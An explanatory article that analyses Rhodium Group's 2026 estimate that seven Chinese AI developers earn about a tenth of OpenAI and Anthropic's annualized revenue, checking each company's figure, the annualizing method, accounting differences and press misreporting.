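# Rhodium Group's estimate that Chinese AI developers earn a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn

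## What the report set out to measure

On 17 September 2026 the research firm Rhodium Group estimated that China's main AI model businesses were taking in revenue at a combined rate of about $10.7 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading American AI startups, were together taking in about $105 billion a year, roughly ten times as much.

Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, by Endeavour Tian and Logan Wright, is mostly about where Chinese companies find the money for data centers and chips, and how long they can keep finding it. It compares Chinese AI developers' revenue with that of OpenAI and Anthropic because revenue is one of the ways a company can pay for chips. Whatever revenue does not cover has to come from shareholders, banks, the state or another business the company owns. Rhodium Group is an American firm that analyzes China's economy and policy for governments,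 companies and institutional investors. Wright is a partner there, and Tian is a research analyst on its China markets team who, according to her Rhodium Group biography, builds datasets that track stress in China's financial system.

Tian and Wright open with four takeaways. China's AI build-out is still only 15 to 20% the size of the American one, although they expect Chinese spending to double in 2026 to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) and reach $193 billion in 2027. Shortages of both money and chips hold that spending back. Revenue falls far short of what the companies plan to spend, and the big internet groups' other businesses depend on Chinese households that are cutting back. Chinese firms raise outside money mainly by selling shares and borrowing from banks, while American firms have turned to the bond market. Lastly, Chinese AI firms look far behind American ones in revenue and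 profitability, so further expansion probably depends on the stock market. Tian and Wright expect the state to keep favoring chips over the labs that train the most advanced models, even if it invests more aggressively.

The tenfold gap is evidence for that last point, but it does not rank the models themselves, because a country can have equally good models and still be far behind in selling them. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which Rhodium Group published a month earlier, assessed the AI industry layer by layer. It rated AI models "G7+ and China at parity", G7+ being its label for a group of advanced economies, but judged the G7+ dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure.

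### The companies

Seven Chinese companies make up the $10.7 billion, according to *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). Three of them are internet groups that spend heavily on AI, though it is not their main business.

ByteDance owns TikTok and its Chinese sister app Douyin, and runs Doubao, a chatbot with more than 200 million users a day. 虎嗅网's *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账，发现了一些有意思的洞见……* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, cites figures from Tian and Wright that put Doubao's revenue at under 1 million yuan a day, mostly from commissions on shopping, compared with more than 1 billion yuan a day from advertising on Douyin. At that rate Doubao would bring in at most about $55 million a year, a little over 1% of the $4 billion that Rhodium Group assigns to ByteDance's AI business, so the rest must come from other sources.

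Alibaba, the e-commerce group, develops the Qwen family of models through its subsidiary Alibaba Cloud. Kuaishou runs a short-video app that competes with Douyin and sells a video generator named Kling.

The other four are specialist developers that survived what Chinese commentators called the "hundred-model war" of 2023, which Global Neighbours says left only a handful of leading startups. DeepSeek began in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and became known for models that rivaled American ones while using less computing power. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, makes the GLM models. MiniMax makes multimedia tools for consumers, including the video generator Hailuo and the companion app Talkie. Z.ai and MiniMax have sold shares to the public and so publish accounts, which DeepSeek and Moonshot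 do not.

Of the two American companies, OpenAI makes ChatGPT and Anthropic makes Claude, which sells especially well to programmers. There is a reasonable case for using them to represent the leaders, because The Decoder, citing an analysis by The Information, reports that they collect 89% of the revenue of 34 top AI startups. But Google, Meta and Microsoft are not startups, and their AI sales are missing from the $105 billion. Rhodium Group has therefore compared seven Chinese companies, including two of the country's largest internet groups, with two American startups. A comparison of the two countries as a whole would also have to include Google's Gemini sales and the AI sales of Tencent and Baidu.

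Elsewhere in the report, Tian and Wright examine the spending of 13 listed firms. Only three of the seven, Alibaba, Z.ai and MiniMax, are among them.

### The terms of the comparison

Annualized revenue, usually shortened to ARR, is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. (The letters stand for "annual recurring revenue", a term from the subscription software business, though a customer who pays by use may not come back next month.) The result can depend heavily on the period chosen. Multiplying Z.ai's August 2026 sales of access to its models by twelve gives $1.6 billion a year, which implies about $133 million for the month. Multiplying its latest week by 52 gives $2 billion. Both annualized figures appear in 虎嗅网's *从40亿到130亿美元，中国大模型这波增长，可能和你想得不一样* (2026), an earlier Huxiu article, which also reports that Z.ai earned more from this business in August alone than in the first half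 of the year. A company growing that fast has an annualized revenue far above what it has earned in any twelve months. The measure shows how fast money is coming in now, and it is a forecast only if the pace holds.

Rhodium Group also took the seven companies' figures from different months between March and August 2026, using July for ByteDance and August for Alibaba, so the $10.7 billion does not describe any single month. The companies were growing so fast that a March figure understates what they were earning by August.

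Most of the revenue at issue comes from people and companies paying to use a model. Some pay a monthly subscription for a chatbot, such as $20 for ChatGPT Plus. Others send requests from their own software through an interface called an API and pay by the token, a unit of text somewhat shorter than a word. Fortune (2026) reported that a million tokens of output, roughly 750,000 words, cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable model and about $0.87 from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A customer who switched from Fable to DeepSeek for that much output would reduce the industry's total revenue by more than $49.

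In model-as-a-service (MaaS), a provider runs a model on its own machines and charges customers to use it. A shop that builds a customer service assistant on Qwen, for example, might rent the model from Alibaba Cloud instead of running its own servers. ByteDance's missing revenue belongs in this category. According to 张's article *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, the research group Epoch AI has made a separate count with the same figures for ByteDance and Alibaba, and considers them mainly MaaS sales. Neither figure includes everything the two companies earn with the help of AI. If a better model helps Douyin place advertisements, the gain is counted as advertising revenue.

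Whether the developer gets paid at all depends on whether its model is open or closed. A model's weights are the numbers inside it that determine its response to an input. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* defines an open-weight model as one whose weights anyone may download, use and modify, and so run without going through the developer's app or API. OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights of their leading models, so a customer who wants Claude has to buy it from Anthropic or from a cloud company that has a deal with Anthropic. When Z.ai released the weights of GLM 5.3 Flash on 26 August 2026, other companies began selling access to it within hours, and twelve were doing so a day later. Z.ai had no right to a share of what customers paid those companies unless they had agreed to give it one. Revenue is therefore a poor guide to how much people use Chinese models, but Tian and Wright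 wanted to know how much the developers can spend, and revenue is a fair guide to that.

Hyperscalers are companies that run very large cloud data centers. Tian and Wright count Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu in China, and Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle in the United States. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on things that last for years, here mostly chips, servers and buildings. Alibaba invested 126 billion yuan in the fiscal year that ended in March 2026, up from 86 billion the year before. BOFIT (2026), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, attributes the increase largely to cloud computing and data centers.

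Comparing investment with revenue shows why a study of financing needed a revenue figure. China's expected AI capex for 2026 is about thirteen times its model developers' $10.7 billion in revenue. For the United States, Rhodium Group's estimate of around $800 billion in data center investment is nearly eight times OpenAI and Anthropic's $105 billion in revenue. These ratios are crude, since the companies that spend are mostly not the ones that earn, and data centers also serve ordinary cloud customers, search and shopping. Still, model developers' revenue falls far short of the investment in both countries, and the gap is proportionally larger in China.

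### How the press reported it

The American business broadcaster CNBC covered the comparison on the day of publication, and much of the world's press picked it up from CNBC. CNBC added that Z.ai had told investors its annualized revenue was $1.8 billion and had raised its year-end forecast from $2.4 billion to $3 billion, according to Finance.ua's Ukrainian summary of the story, *Усі китайські ШІ-компанії разом заробляють у 10 разів менше*. Moonshot declined to comment on the valuations, which it dismissed as market rumor and speculation, and DeepSeek did not reply. Wright told CNBC that a shortage of funding would make it much harder for China's leading labs to grow sustainably.

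According to Finance.ua's headline, all Chinese AI companies together earn a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. That is too broad, because the estimate covers seven companies, which are the main part of the Chinese industry but not all of it. The error may have come from Rhodium Group, which other outlets quote as writing about "all" Chinese AI models.

A day later, 俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *消费者新闻与商业频道：美国人工智能公司的收入是中国竞争对手的数十倍* (2026), from the Chinese-language service of the Russian state agency Sputnik, made a worse mistake. Its headline says American AI companies earn "dozens of times" what their Chinese rivals earn, but the article quotes Rhodium Group's figure of about 10%, which means the American companies earn about ten times as much. The headline is wrong for the two groups as a whole and holds only for some pairs of individual companies. OpenAI's $40 billion, for example, is 40 times Moonshot's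 $1 billion and 80 times DeepSeek's $500 million.

Sputnik also presents the Chinese figures, which are annualized rates from 2026, as income for 2025. The agency gives MiniMax $800 million for 2025, but by Huxiu's account the company's annualized revenue was only about $100 million that December. Z.ai's was $74 million in January 2026. Sputnik gives Z.ai $1 billion, which is Moonshot's figure, and omits Moonshot. It ends by reporting that the researchers think investors' enthusiasm secures good growth prospects for the Chinese firms. Tian and Wright are much more pessimistic. They say further growth depends on the stock market, and they call the valuations of Moonshot and DeepSeek excessive relative to revenue.

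Some coverage makes smaller errors about where figures come from or which period they cover. China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026), which condenses an International Business Times article about the CNBC story, describes Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek as "reporting" their annualized revenue. According to Finance.ua's account of the CNBC story, those three figures come from Rhodium Group, and only Z.ai's comes from the company itself. Phoenix compares the three Chinese hyperscalers' free cash flow of minus 16 billion yuan in the first half of 2026 with plus 170 billion "a year earlier". Free cash flow did fall, but the 170 billion is for all of 2025, so the periods do not match. A summary box in the October article *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026), from Huxiu (虎嗅网), dates the 932 billion yuan of infrastructure spending to 2025, but Tian and Wright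 expect it in 2026.

The most accurate reading of the report came late, in November, from Huxiu. It accepted the tenfold gap but told its readers that Rhodium Group was really asking where the money for AI comes from and how long it can last, since both countries are investing far more than their companies' cash flow can cover.

By then a second estimate was in circulation. EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* appeared on 10 November and again put the Chinese total at about a tenth of $105 billion. The six-firm count is Epoch AI's and leaves out Kuaishou. A third tenfold comparison concerns spending. In August BOFIT cited a Rhodium Group estimate that American companies had invested about ten times as much in data centers as Chinese ones in 2025.

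## How the revenue of each company was estimated

Tian and Wright could start from numbers that some of the companies had announced, but they had to estimate revenue for the others. The table uses the amounts that Phoenix (凤凰网) and China Money Network published.

| Company | Annualized revenue | Month in 2026 | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | about $4.0 billion | July | Company announcement |
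| Alibaba | $2.4 billion | August | Company statement on an earnings call |
| Z.ai | $1.6 billion | August | Probably company disclosure; sales of model access only |
| Moonshot | $1.0 billion | Between March and August | Rhodium Group estimate |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion | August | Rhodium Group estimate |
| DeepSeek | $0.5 billion | Between March and August | Rhodium Group estimate |
| Kuaishou | about $0.4 billion | Between March and August | Remainder: the total minus the other six |
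| **Seven Chinese companies** | **$10.7 billion** | | |
| OpenAI | $40 billion | Mid-September at the latest | Reported revenue, original source unclear |
| Anthropic | $65 billion | Mid-September at the latest | Reported revenue, original source unclear |
| **Two American companies** | **$105 billion** | | |

The first six Chinese amounts add up to $10.3 billion. The missing $0.4 billion should be Kuaishou's revenue from Kling. Because of rounding, each of the six amounts could be off by up to $50 million, so Kling could be earning anything from about $0.1 billion to $0.7 billion. DeepSeek's revenue, for example, seems to be nearer $450 million, because Rhodium Group puts its valuation at 163 times its revenue and China Money Network gives the valuation as $74 billion. Still, $0.4 billion is plausible. The investment bank Goldman Sachs forecast that Kling's revenue could reach $1 billion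 by the end of the year, according to Cheng's article *China’s Z.ai reaches USD 1 billion in ARR after 15-fold growth* on the business news site KrASIA.

The Chinese developers' combined revenue of $10.7 billion is 10.2% of the $105 billion earned by OpenAI and Anthropic, which is the "tenth" in the headlines. ByteDance and Alibaba earn $6.4 billion, or 60%, of the Chinese total. The four Chinese startups (Z.ai, Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek) together earn $3.9 billion, only 3.7% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. This comparison between startups is arguably more important for a study of who can afford chips, since ByteDance and Alibaba can draw on revenue from advertising and shopping, while a startup has only its own sales and its investors' money.

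### ByteDance and Alibaba

On 30 July, ByteDance said that its large-model business had annualized revenue of $4 billion, based on July's average consumption, and that this was more than all other Chinese model companies combined. The Chinese financial news outlet Caixin (财新网) reported the company's figure in *字节跳动调整AI业务架构 大模型业务ARR为40亿美元* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, writes in *ByteDance tops China’s AI revenue at $4bn, folds Lark into Doubao* that this is the largest AI revenue any Chinese company has publicly claimed.

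ByteDance's claim about its rivals is true only if some of them are excluded. The other six companies in Rhodium Group's count together earn $6.7 billion, well above $4 billion. The four startups alone earn $3.9 billion, and they earned less in July, when Z.ai was smaller. ByteDance was presumably comparing itself with specialist developers, not Alibaba.

A large part of the $4 billion appears to come from video. Cheng reports that Seedance 2.0, ByteDance's video generator, was bringing in nearly 1 billion yuan a month by mid-July. That is about $1.8 billion a year, or 44% of the total.

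每经网's *字节跳动调整AI业务组织，对豆包、飞书与火山引擎进行重组整合* (2026), from the newspaper National Business Daily, reports that use of the Doubao models exceeded 180 trillion tokens a day in June. At that volume, $4 billion a year for text models comes to about six cents per million tokens. The token count presumably includes the free chatbot, and the low average suggests that ByteDance valued its own apps' use at far less than the price an outside customer would pay.

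Volcano Engine earned about 1.5 billion yuan ($221 million) from MaaS in 2025, according to Cheng, in *ByteDance raises Volcano Engine’s MaaS revenue target on Seedance 2.0 growth*. At the end of 2025 its target for 2026 was 10 billion yuan, and by April managers had raised it to 15 billion ($2.2 billion). ByteDance's annualized figure for July, $4 billion or roughly 27 billion yuan, is far above that target, but the two aren't directly comparable. The July figure is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, while the target is for revenue over the calendar year, including the slow months at the start.

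Alibaba's figure has the clearest source. On the earnings call for the June quarter, management said that the annualized revenue of its "model and application services, including MaaS" had passed 16 billion yuan, according to StatementDog's *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2027 Q1 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript on a stock data site. (Alibaba's fiscal year starts in April, so the June quarter of 2026 is the first of fiscal 2027.) Alibaba published the results on 20 August (Alibaba Group, *Alibaba’s Full-Stack AI Accelerates Monetization with 22-Quarter-High Cloud Growth*, 2026). At Rhodium Group's exchange rate of about 6.7 yuan to the dollar, 16 billion yuan is $2.4 billion.

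The $2.4 billion covers models and applications but not AI chip rentals, which Alibaba's management described as a separate layer of AI revenue. That total works out at $0.6 billion a quarter, about 8% of the $7.1 billion that Alibaba Group reports for its cloud and computing business. China AI Map, an anonymous tracking site, credited Alibaba with about $4.9 billion in June for what it labels "platform AI", a broader category. The site is weak evidence for the amount, but its figure shows that the choice of definition can matter as much as the choice of month.

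### Why Z.ai has three different figures

Press reports in the summer and autumn of 2026 gave Z.ai's annualized revenue as $1 billion, $1.6 billion or $1.8 billion. According to Cheng, "multiple independent sources" leaked the $1 billion figure to the Chinese technology news outlet 36Kr, saying Z.ai had reached it in July. An investor said nobody had expected the company to reach $1 billion before the end of the year.

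Rhodium Group used the $1.6 billion figure implied by Z.ai's MaaS sales in August. According to 张, the $1.8 billion figure that Z.ai gave investors also appears in Epoch AI's September count.

All three figures can be right, because Z.ai's annualized revenue rose almost 22-fold between January and August, or about 55% a month if growth was steady. At that rate, January's $74 million would have grown to $1.03 billion in July, very close to what 36Kr's sources said, and August's $1.6 billion would have reached $1.8 billion in eight more days.

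The higher number could also reflect a difference in scope, because the $1.6 billion covers only MaaS and Z.ai also installs models on customers' own machines. 张 reports that these installations made up 13.5% of Z.ai's revenue in the first half of 2026. If that share had held in August, the whole company would have been at about $1.85 billion. The share was probably lower by then because MaaS was growing so quickly, so the date seems to explain more of the difference than the scope does.

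It is unclear why Tian and Wright didn't use $1.8 billion. They may have finished too early to include it, since the file name of Rhodium Group's PDF contains the date 10 September, a week before publication. Using $1.8 billion would hardly change the main result, raising the Chinese total to $10.9 billion and the ratio from 10.2% to 10.4%. The four startups would still come to less than 4%.

The $1 billion that Sputnik gave for Z.ai in September looks like Moonshot's figure misplaced, and probably matches the July leak only by chance.

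### The figures with no clear origin

The evidence is weakest for Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek. All three revenue figures are Rhodium Group's own estimates, and the coverage doesn't explain how Tian and Wright made them. MiniMax's figure at least has a date, because Huxiu reports the company's growth from February to August.

The estimate of DeepSeek's revenue is the most open to dispute. Epoch AI puts it at about $1 billion, according to 张, twice Rhodium Group's figure. Doubling DeepSeek's revenue would raise the ratio for all seven companies only to 10.7%, but it makes more difference when only the startups are compared. With Epoch AI's figures for both DeepSeek and Z.ai, the four Chinese startups earn $4.6 billion, or 4.4% of the American total. Whether they earn less than 4% therefore depends on which estimate of DeepSeek's revenue is used, though their share is well below 10% under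 every estimate.

The American figures are much larger, and a mistake in them would matter more. Sputnik quotes Rhodium Group as comparing the Chinese total with the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic "reported", which suggests that Tian and Wright collected these two numbers rather than modeling them. Epoch AI uses the same $40 billion and $65 billion, but both research groups may have taken them from the same announcements or news stories, so their agreement may not be independent confirmation.

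### Adding up different months

The revenue figures date from March to August, and the date used for a single company can change the ratio. At a growth rate of 55% a month, Z.ai's annualized revenue in March would have been about $180 million. If Tian and Wright had used a March figure for Z.ai, the Chinese total would have been $9.3 billion and the ratio would have fallen below 9%.

Old figures for the other Chinese companies make their total too low in the same way. The figures for Z.ai, Alibaba and MiniMax are from August. The remaining four companies, including ByteDance, whose figure is from July, account for $5.9 billion of the total. Their combined revenue would need to have almost doubled by August to raise the overall ratio from 10% to 15%. A company whose figure is from March could well have doubled its revenue by then, but ByteDance, which accounts for $4 billion of the $5.9 billion,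 had only one month to do so.

The American figures were also changing, by larger amounts. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $45 billion in May, according to Global Neighbours' *China’s tech sector catches AI funding fever*. By mid-September it was $65 billion. Anthropic had added roughly $5 billion a month, more than the combined revenue of the four Chinese startups.

Comparing figures from different dates could therefore make the gap look considerably smaller. China AI Map put Anthropic's revenue at about $47 billion and OpenAI's at about $25 billion in June, for a total of $72 billion. Rhodium Group's Chinese total, which includes July and August figures, would be 15% of that older American total. The increase from 10% would be due entirely to the difference in dates.

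Because the revenue figures are from different dates, "about a tenth" is a better description of the Chinese share than 10.2%. The mixed dates probably make the share look a little too small, but only much larger errors would turn a tenth into a quarter.

### Growth during 2026

Z.ai's rise is the most dramatic of the seven. Cheng notes that it went from $100 million to $1 billion in annualized revenue in five months, while Anthropic took 15. Z.ai raised its API prices by a cumulative 83% in the first quarter of 2026, and use still increased by about 400%. Cheng links its success to coding, where Z.ai began to concentrate its resources in early 2025.

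MiniMax's revenue grew about fourfold between February and August, according to Huxiu, which would put it at roughly $200 million in February. Usage grew much faster, with customers consuming 20 times as many tokens in July as in January. The two periods don't match exactly, but MiniMax must have been earning far less per token by the summer, whether because it cut prices, customers moved to cheaper models or more of the use was free.

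Alibaba was growing quickly from a larger base. In May, according to Alibaba Cloud, chief executive Eddie Wu said he expected annualized revenue from model and application services to pass 10 billion yuan in the June quarter and 30 billion by the end of the year. The 16 billion yuan that Alibaba announced in August is a little over half the year-end goal, so the business would have to almost double in about four months to reach it.

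Despite this growth, forecasts suggest that the Chinese companies are not about to close the gap. If by December Alibaba reaches its 30 billion yuan ($4.5 billion), Z.ai reaches the $3 billion it has forecast, Kling reaches Goldman Sachs's $1 billion and the other four companies don't grow at all, the Chinese total will rise from $10.7 billion to $14.8 billion. Huxiu cites a New York Times report that Anthropic's annualized revenue should exceed $100 billion by the end of the year. Even if OpenAI stays at $40 billion, the American total would then be $140 billion, and the Chinese total would be 10.6% of that.

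This exercise is rough, and holding ByteDance's and OpenAI's revenue flat surely understates both the Chinese and the American totals. But it shows that three of the Chinese companies could meet ambitious targets and the ratio would barely change, because Anthropic would have added $35 billion in the same few months.

### The ranking of November 2025

A ranking published in November 2025 by the Chinese research firm Unique Research and the San Francisco consultancy Tech Buzz China gives some idea of where the two sides stood a year before Rhodium's estimate. It lists the 100 AI apps from private companies with the highest annualized revenue, using figures for August 2025. The Star's *Chinese AI app startups lag behind US peers in making money*, a reprint of a South China Morning Post story, reports that only four Chinese developers made the list. Their combined annualized revenue was $447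 million, or 1.23% of the list's total of $36.4 billion. OpenAI was first with about $17 billion and Anthropic second with about $7 billion.

Most of the Chinese companies in the ranking have little to do with those in Rhodium Group's count. The highest, at number 20, was Glority, whose app PictureThis identifies plants from photographs. Glority's estimated $173 million was more than twice Z.ai's annualized revenue five months later. The others were ByteDance, the education company Zuoyebang and Plaud, which makes a note-taking app. The researchers classed Plaud as Chinese although it is registered in the United States. The ranking included none of the four startups that Rhodium Group counted, and it left out apps from publicly traded technology giants such as Alibaba and Tencent.

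Unique Research also used a different method. Its head, Delta Wu, said the firm modeled revenue partly by tracking how many visitors each product's website sent to payment services such as Stripe. That should work reasonably well for monthly subscriptions, but it seems less suited to cloud customers who pay invoices for billions of tokens. ByteDance and Alibaba now earn much of their AI revenue from such customers.

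The two studies therefore don't show a rise from about 1% to 10% in a year. Chinese companies did catch up somewhat in relative terms. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew a little more than fourfold between the two studies, from $24 billion to $105 billion, while ByteDance and Z.ai both grew much faster. But the gap in dollars widened, from at most $24 billion in August 2025, which was all the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic had, to about $94 billion a year later.

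## Annualized revenue checked against published accounts

Z.ai, MiniMax and Anthropic sell little besides AI and have published accounts that cover 2026, so readers can compare their annualized revenue with their booked revenue. Booked revenue is the amount a company records for services it has already delivered. A customer who pays $1,200 in January for a year's subscription adds $100 to booked revenue each month.

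Anthropic's annualized revenue is close to the figure in its accounts, but Z.ai's is more than five times the figure implied by its half-year accounts, mainly because Z.ai was growing much faster than Anthropic.

### The arithmetic

Annualizing a week or a month gives a more current figure than multiplying a quarter by 4, but a few unusual days can distort it. Calendar months also differ in length, so a customer who uses the same number of tokens every day will spend 11% more in August than in February, which is three days shorter.

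Anthropic gets around this by treating its two kinds of income separately. As Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, explains, it multiplies the usage fees of the latest 28 days by 13, which covers 364 days, and then adds a month's subscription fees multiplied by 12. ("Run rate" is another name for annualized revenue.)

The gap between annualized revenue and the past year's revenue depends far more on growth than on the calendar. When revenue is flat, the two are equal. If revenue grows 5% a month, the annualized figure is 1.3 times the past year's revenue, and at 10% a month it is 1.6 times. At the 55% a month that Z.ai averaged between January and August, it is 4.3 times.

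Annualizing revenue distorts Rhodium Group's ratio unless both sides are growing at the same pace. It makes the faster-growing side look larger relative to the other, and in the summer of 2026 the faster-growing side was probably the Chinese one.

### Z.ai

Z.ai's annualized revenue is $1.6 billion based on its August sales and $2 billion based on its latest week. Two weeks of growth at 55% a month would account for the difference.

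Z.ai's revenue from all its businesses was 957 million yuan (about $142 million) in the first half of 2026. Doubling that gives $284 million a year, less than a fifth of the August figure.

The accounts can still be used to test the annualized figures. Suppose Z.ai's monthly sales of model access grew by the same percentage each month, from about $6 million in January, the amount implied by its $74 million annualized figure, to $133 million in August. Sales from January through June would then total about $145 million. Installations on customers' own machines brought in 13.5% of the company's actual revenue in that period, so model access brought in at most the rest, $123 million. The estimate is about 18% above that maximum, which is fairly close for such a crude assumption.

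A figure for March fits the accounts less well. China AI Map's page *Revenue & ARR* (2026) puts Z.ai's annualized revenue from model access at about $250 million that month. Interpolating between the January, March and August figures gives about $176 million for the half-year, over 40% more than the accounts allow. Z.ai may have calculated the March figure from the last days of the month, when sales were highest, or growth may have slowed in the spring and then jumped in the summer. The annualized figures do seem too high relative to booked revenue, but by much less than a comparison of $1.6 billion with $284 million suggests, because most of that gap is real growth.

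### MiniMax

MiniMax had revenue of $116.6 million in the first half of 2026, up 283% from a year earlier, according to the October article on Huxiu (虎嗅网). Doubling that gives $233 million, while Rhodium Group's annualized figure for August is $0.8 billion. Rhodium's figure implies revenue of about $67 million in August alone, more than half of MiniMax's total for January through June.

The accounts are more useful for MiniMax than for Z.ai, because MiniMax's $0.8 billion is Rhodium Group's own estimate. *Revenue & ARR* reports that MiniMax's annualized revenue was above $150 million around the time of its annual results in early March. Huxiu's figure of fourfold growth between February and August would turn $150 million into $600 million. If MiniMax grew steadily at that rate, it would have earned about $115 million in the first half, almost exactly what it booked. Steady growth from $200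 million to $800 million would have earned it $153 million, 31% more than it booked.

For MiniMax, annualized revenue of $600 million fits the published accounts better than $800 million. The company could still have reached $800 million if its growth sped up in July and August, and its starting figure, given only as "above $150 million", could have been somewhat higher than that. Using $600 million would lower the Chinese total to $10.5 billion, which is still 10% of the American total.

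The two measures were much closer in 2025, when MiniMax was growing more slowly. Its annualized revenue of about $100 million that December was only 27% above the $79 million it booked for the year.

### When a month is a good guide to a year

Annualized revenue works best for monthly subscriptions. If a million people pay $20 each for a chatbot in a month, the company takes in $20 million, or $240 million annualized. Most subscribers will probably still be paying the next month, so the annualized figure needs only modest corrections for cancellations and new customers.

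Usage billing is less predictable. A software team might spend heavily on an AI agent for six weeks while the agent rewrites an old program, then spend almost nothing. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) warns that Anthropic has to pay for its computing power, but its customers can leave at any time. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), the company's commitments for the 12 months after 30 September come to $70.7 billion. That is about as much as its annualized revenue on that date.

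So far, Anthropic's customers have mostly stayed and spent more. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports net revenue retention of about 900% at the end of September, which means that the group of customers Anthropic had a year earlier was now spending about nine times as much. This is good evidence that the revenue had recurred up to then, though it doesn't guarantee that customers will keep spending.

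Promotions and price changes can make one month's revenue a misleading basis for an annual figure, even if customers stay. 虎嗅网 notes that OpenAI cut the API price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80% on 30 July, so multiplying July's Luna sales by 12 would assume a whole year at the old price. Customers might use enough extra tokens to make up for the cut, but July's revenue can't show whether they will. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price reductions on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters.

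One-off contracts distort annualized revenue more than other sales of the same size. If Z.ai finished a 50 million yuan installation in August, multiplying the month by 12 would add 600 million yuan to its annualized revenue, though it had sold only 50 million yuan of work. This used to be a serious problem with Z.ai, because only 26.3% of its 724 million yuan of revenue in 2025 came from its API and open platform. *Revenue & ARR* warns that much of the rest came from installations at businesses and may not recur. Tian and Wright avoided the problem by counting only Z.ai's sales of model access.

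### Sales through cloud partners

OpenAI and Anthropic also differ in how they count sales made through other companies. Suppose a business spends $100 on Claude through its Amazon cloud account. Under gross booking, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and treats Amazon's share as an expense. Under net booking, it records only what Amazon passes on, which lowers its reported revenue but leaves its profit the same.

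Accounting rules limit a company's choice of how much of a sale to book as revenue. A company that controls the service before the customer receives it is the "principal" and books the full price, while an "agent" that arranges a sale for someone else books only its fee. When one company makes an AI model and another runs the machines and bills the customer, it can be hard to tell which is the principal.

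According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, OpenAI counts about 20 cents of each dollar that customers spend on its models through a cloud partner, and Anthropic counts the whole dollar. *Revenue & ARR*, citing the news site Semafor, describes OpenAI's accounting only as "closer to net" and Anthropic's as "closer to gross". Semafor reported that gross booking would have added as much as $8 billion to OpenAI's annualized revenue of about $25 billion in the spring of 2026.

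Rhodium Group's $105 billion is therefore the sum of two figures calculated under different accounting rules. If both companies reported gross revenue and OpenAI's $40 billion rose by the same proportion as in Semafor's estimate, it would become about $53 billion. The American total would then be $118 billion, and the Chinese companies' $10.7 billion would be 9.1% of it.

Booking revenue net for both companies would raise the ratio instead. How much depends on the share of Anthropic's sales that go through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and on how much of the price those companies keep. If a quarter of Anthropic's $65 billion came through them and it counted 20 cents on the dollar, as OpenAI does, its revenue would fall to $52 billion and the ratio would rise to 11.6%. If half came through them, the ratio would be 13.5%. Even if Anthropic sold nothing directly, which is impossible, the Chinese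 total would be only a fifth of the American one. The 20-cent rate is probably too low, because it reflects OpenAI's contracts and Anthropic may keep far more.

Net revenue is the better measure for Tian and Wright's purpose, because a developer can't buy chips with the part of the price that a cloud partner keeps. The tenfold gap may be slightly too wide on this count, though applying the same accounting rule to every developer wouldn't by itself make their revenues close to equal.

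### Anthropic's filing

Rhodium Group published its comparison before outsiders could check Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 26 October 2026, as American companies must before they first sell shares to the public. An amendment on 2 November added figures for the third quarter, and another on 10 November gave annualized revenue for the end of October.

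Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). It was $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026 and $16.956 billion in the third quarter alone. The quarterly figures for 2026 are unaudited, but a company can be sued for misstating its revenue in an IPO filing, so they are much stronger evidence than a number leaked to the press.

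The table compares each quarter's booked revenue, multiplied by four, with an annualized figure from about the same time. The annualized figure for early 2026 comes from Voronoi (2026), a data graphics site that cites Epoch AI, and the one for May comes from Fortune (2026).

| Quarter of 2026 | Booked revenue | Times four | Annualized figure from about that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.731 billion | $18.9 billion | About $19 billion, early 2026 |
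| April to June | $11.555 billion | $46.2 billion | $47 billion, May |
| July to September | $16.956 billion | $67.8 billion | $65 billion, used by Rhodium Group in September |

Anthropic's annualized figures closely match its accounts in all three quarters, which suggests that it counts cloud partners' sales in much the same way in both. The accounts can therefore confirm the $65 billion, but they can't be used to decide whether gross booking is the fairer rule.

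Rhodium Group's figure of $65 billion for Anthropic was, if anything, a little low for September. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* converts it to about $5.4 billion a month, but Anthropic booked an average of $5.65 billion a month over the third quarter, or $67.8 billion annualized. Ehsan calculates that annualized revenue had reached about $71 billion by 30 September. Assuming steady growth, it would have been near $65 billion at the start of the quarter and about $70 billion in mid-September, so Rhodium Group's figure fits early July better. Using $70 billion would raise the American total to $110 billion and lower the ratio of Chinese to American revenue to 9.7%.

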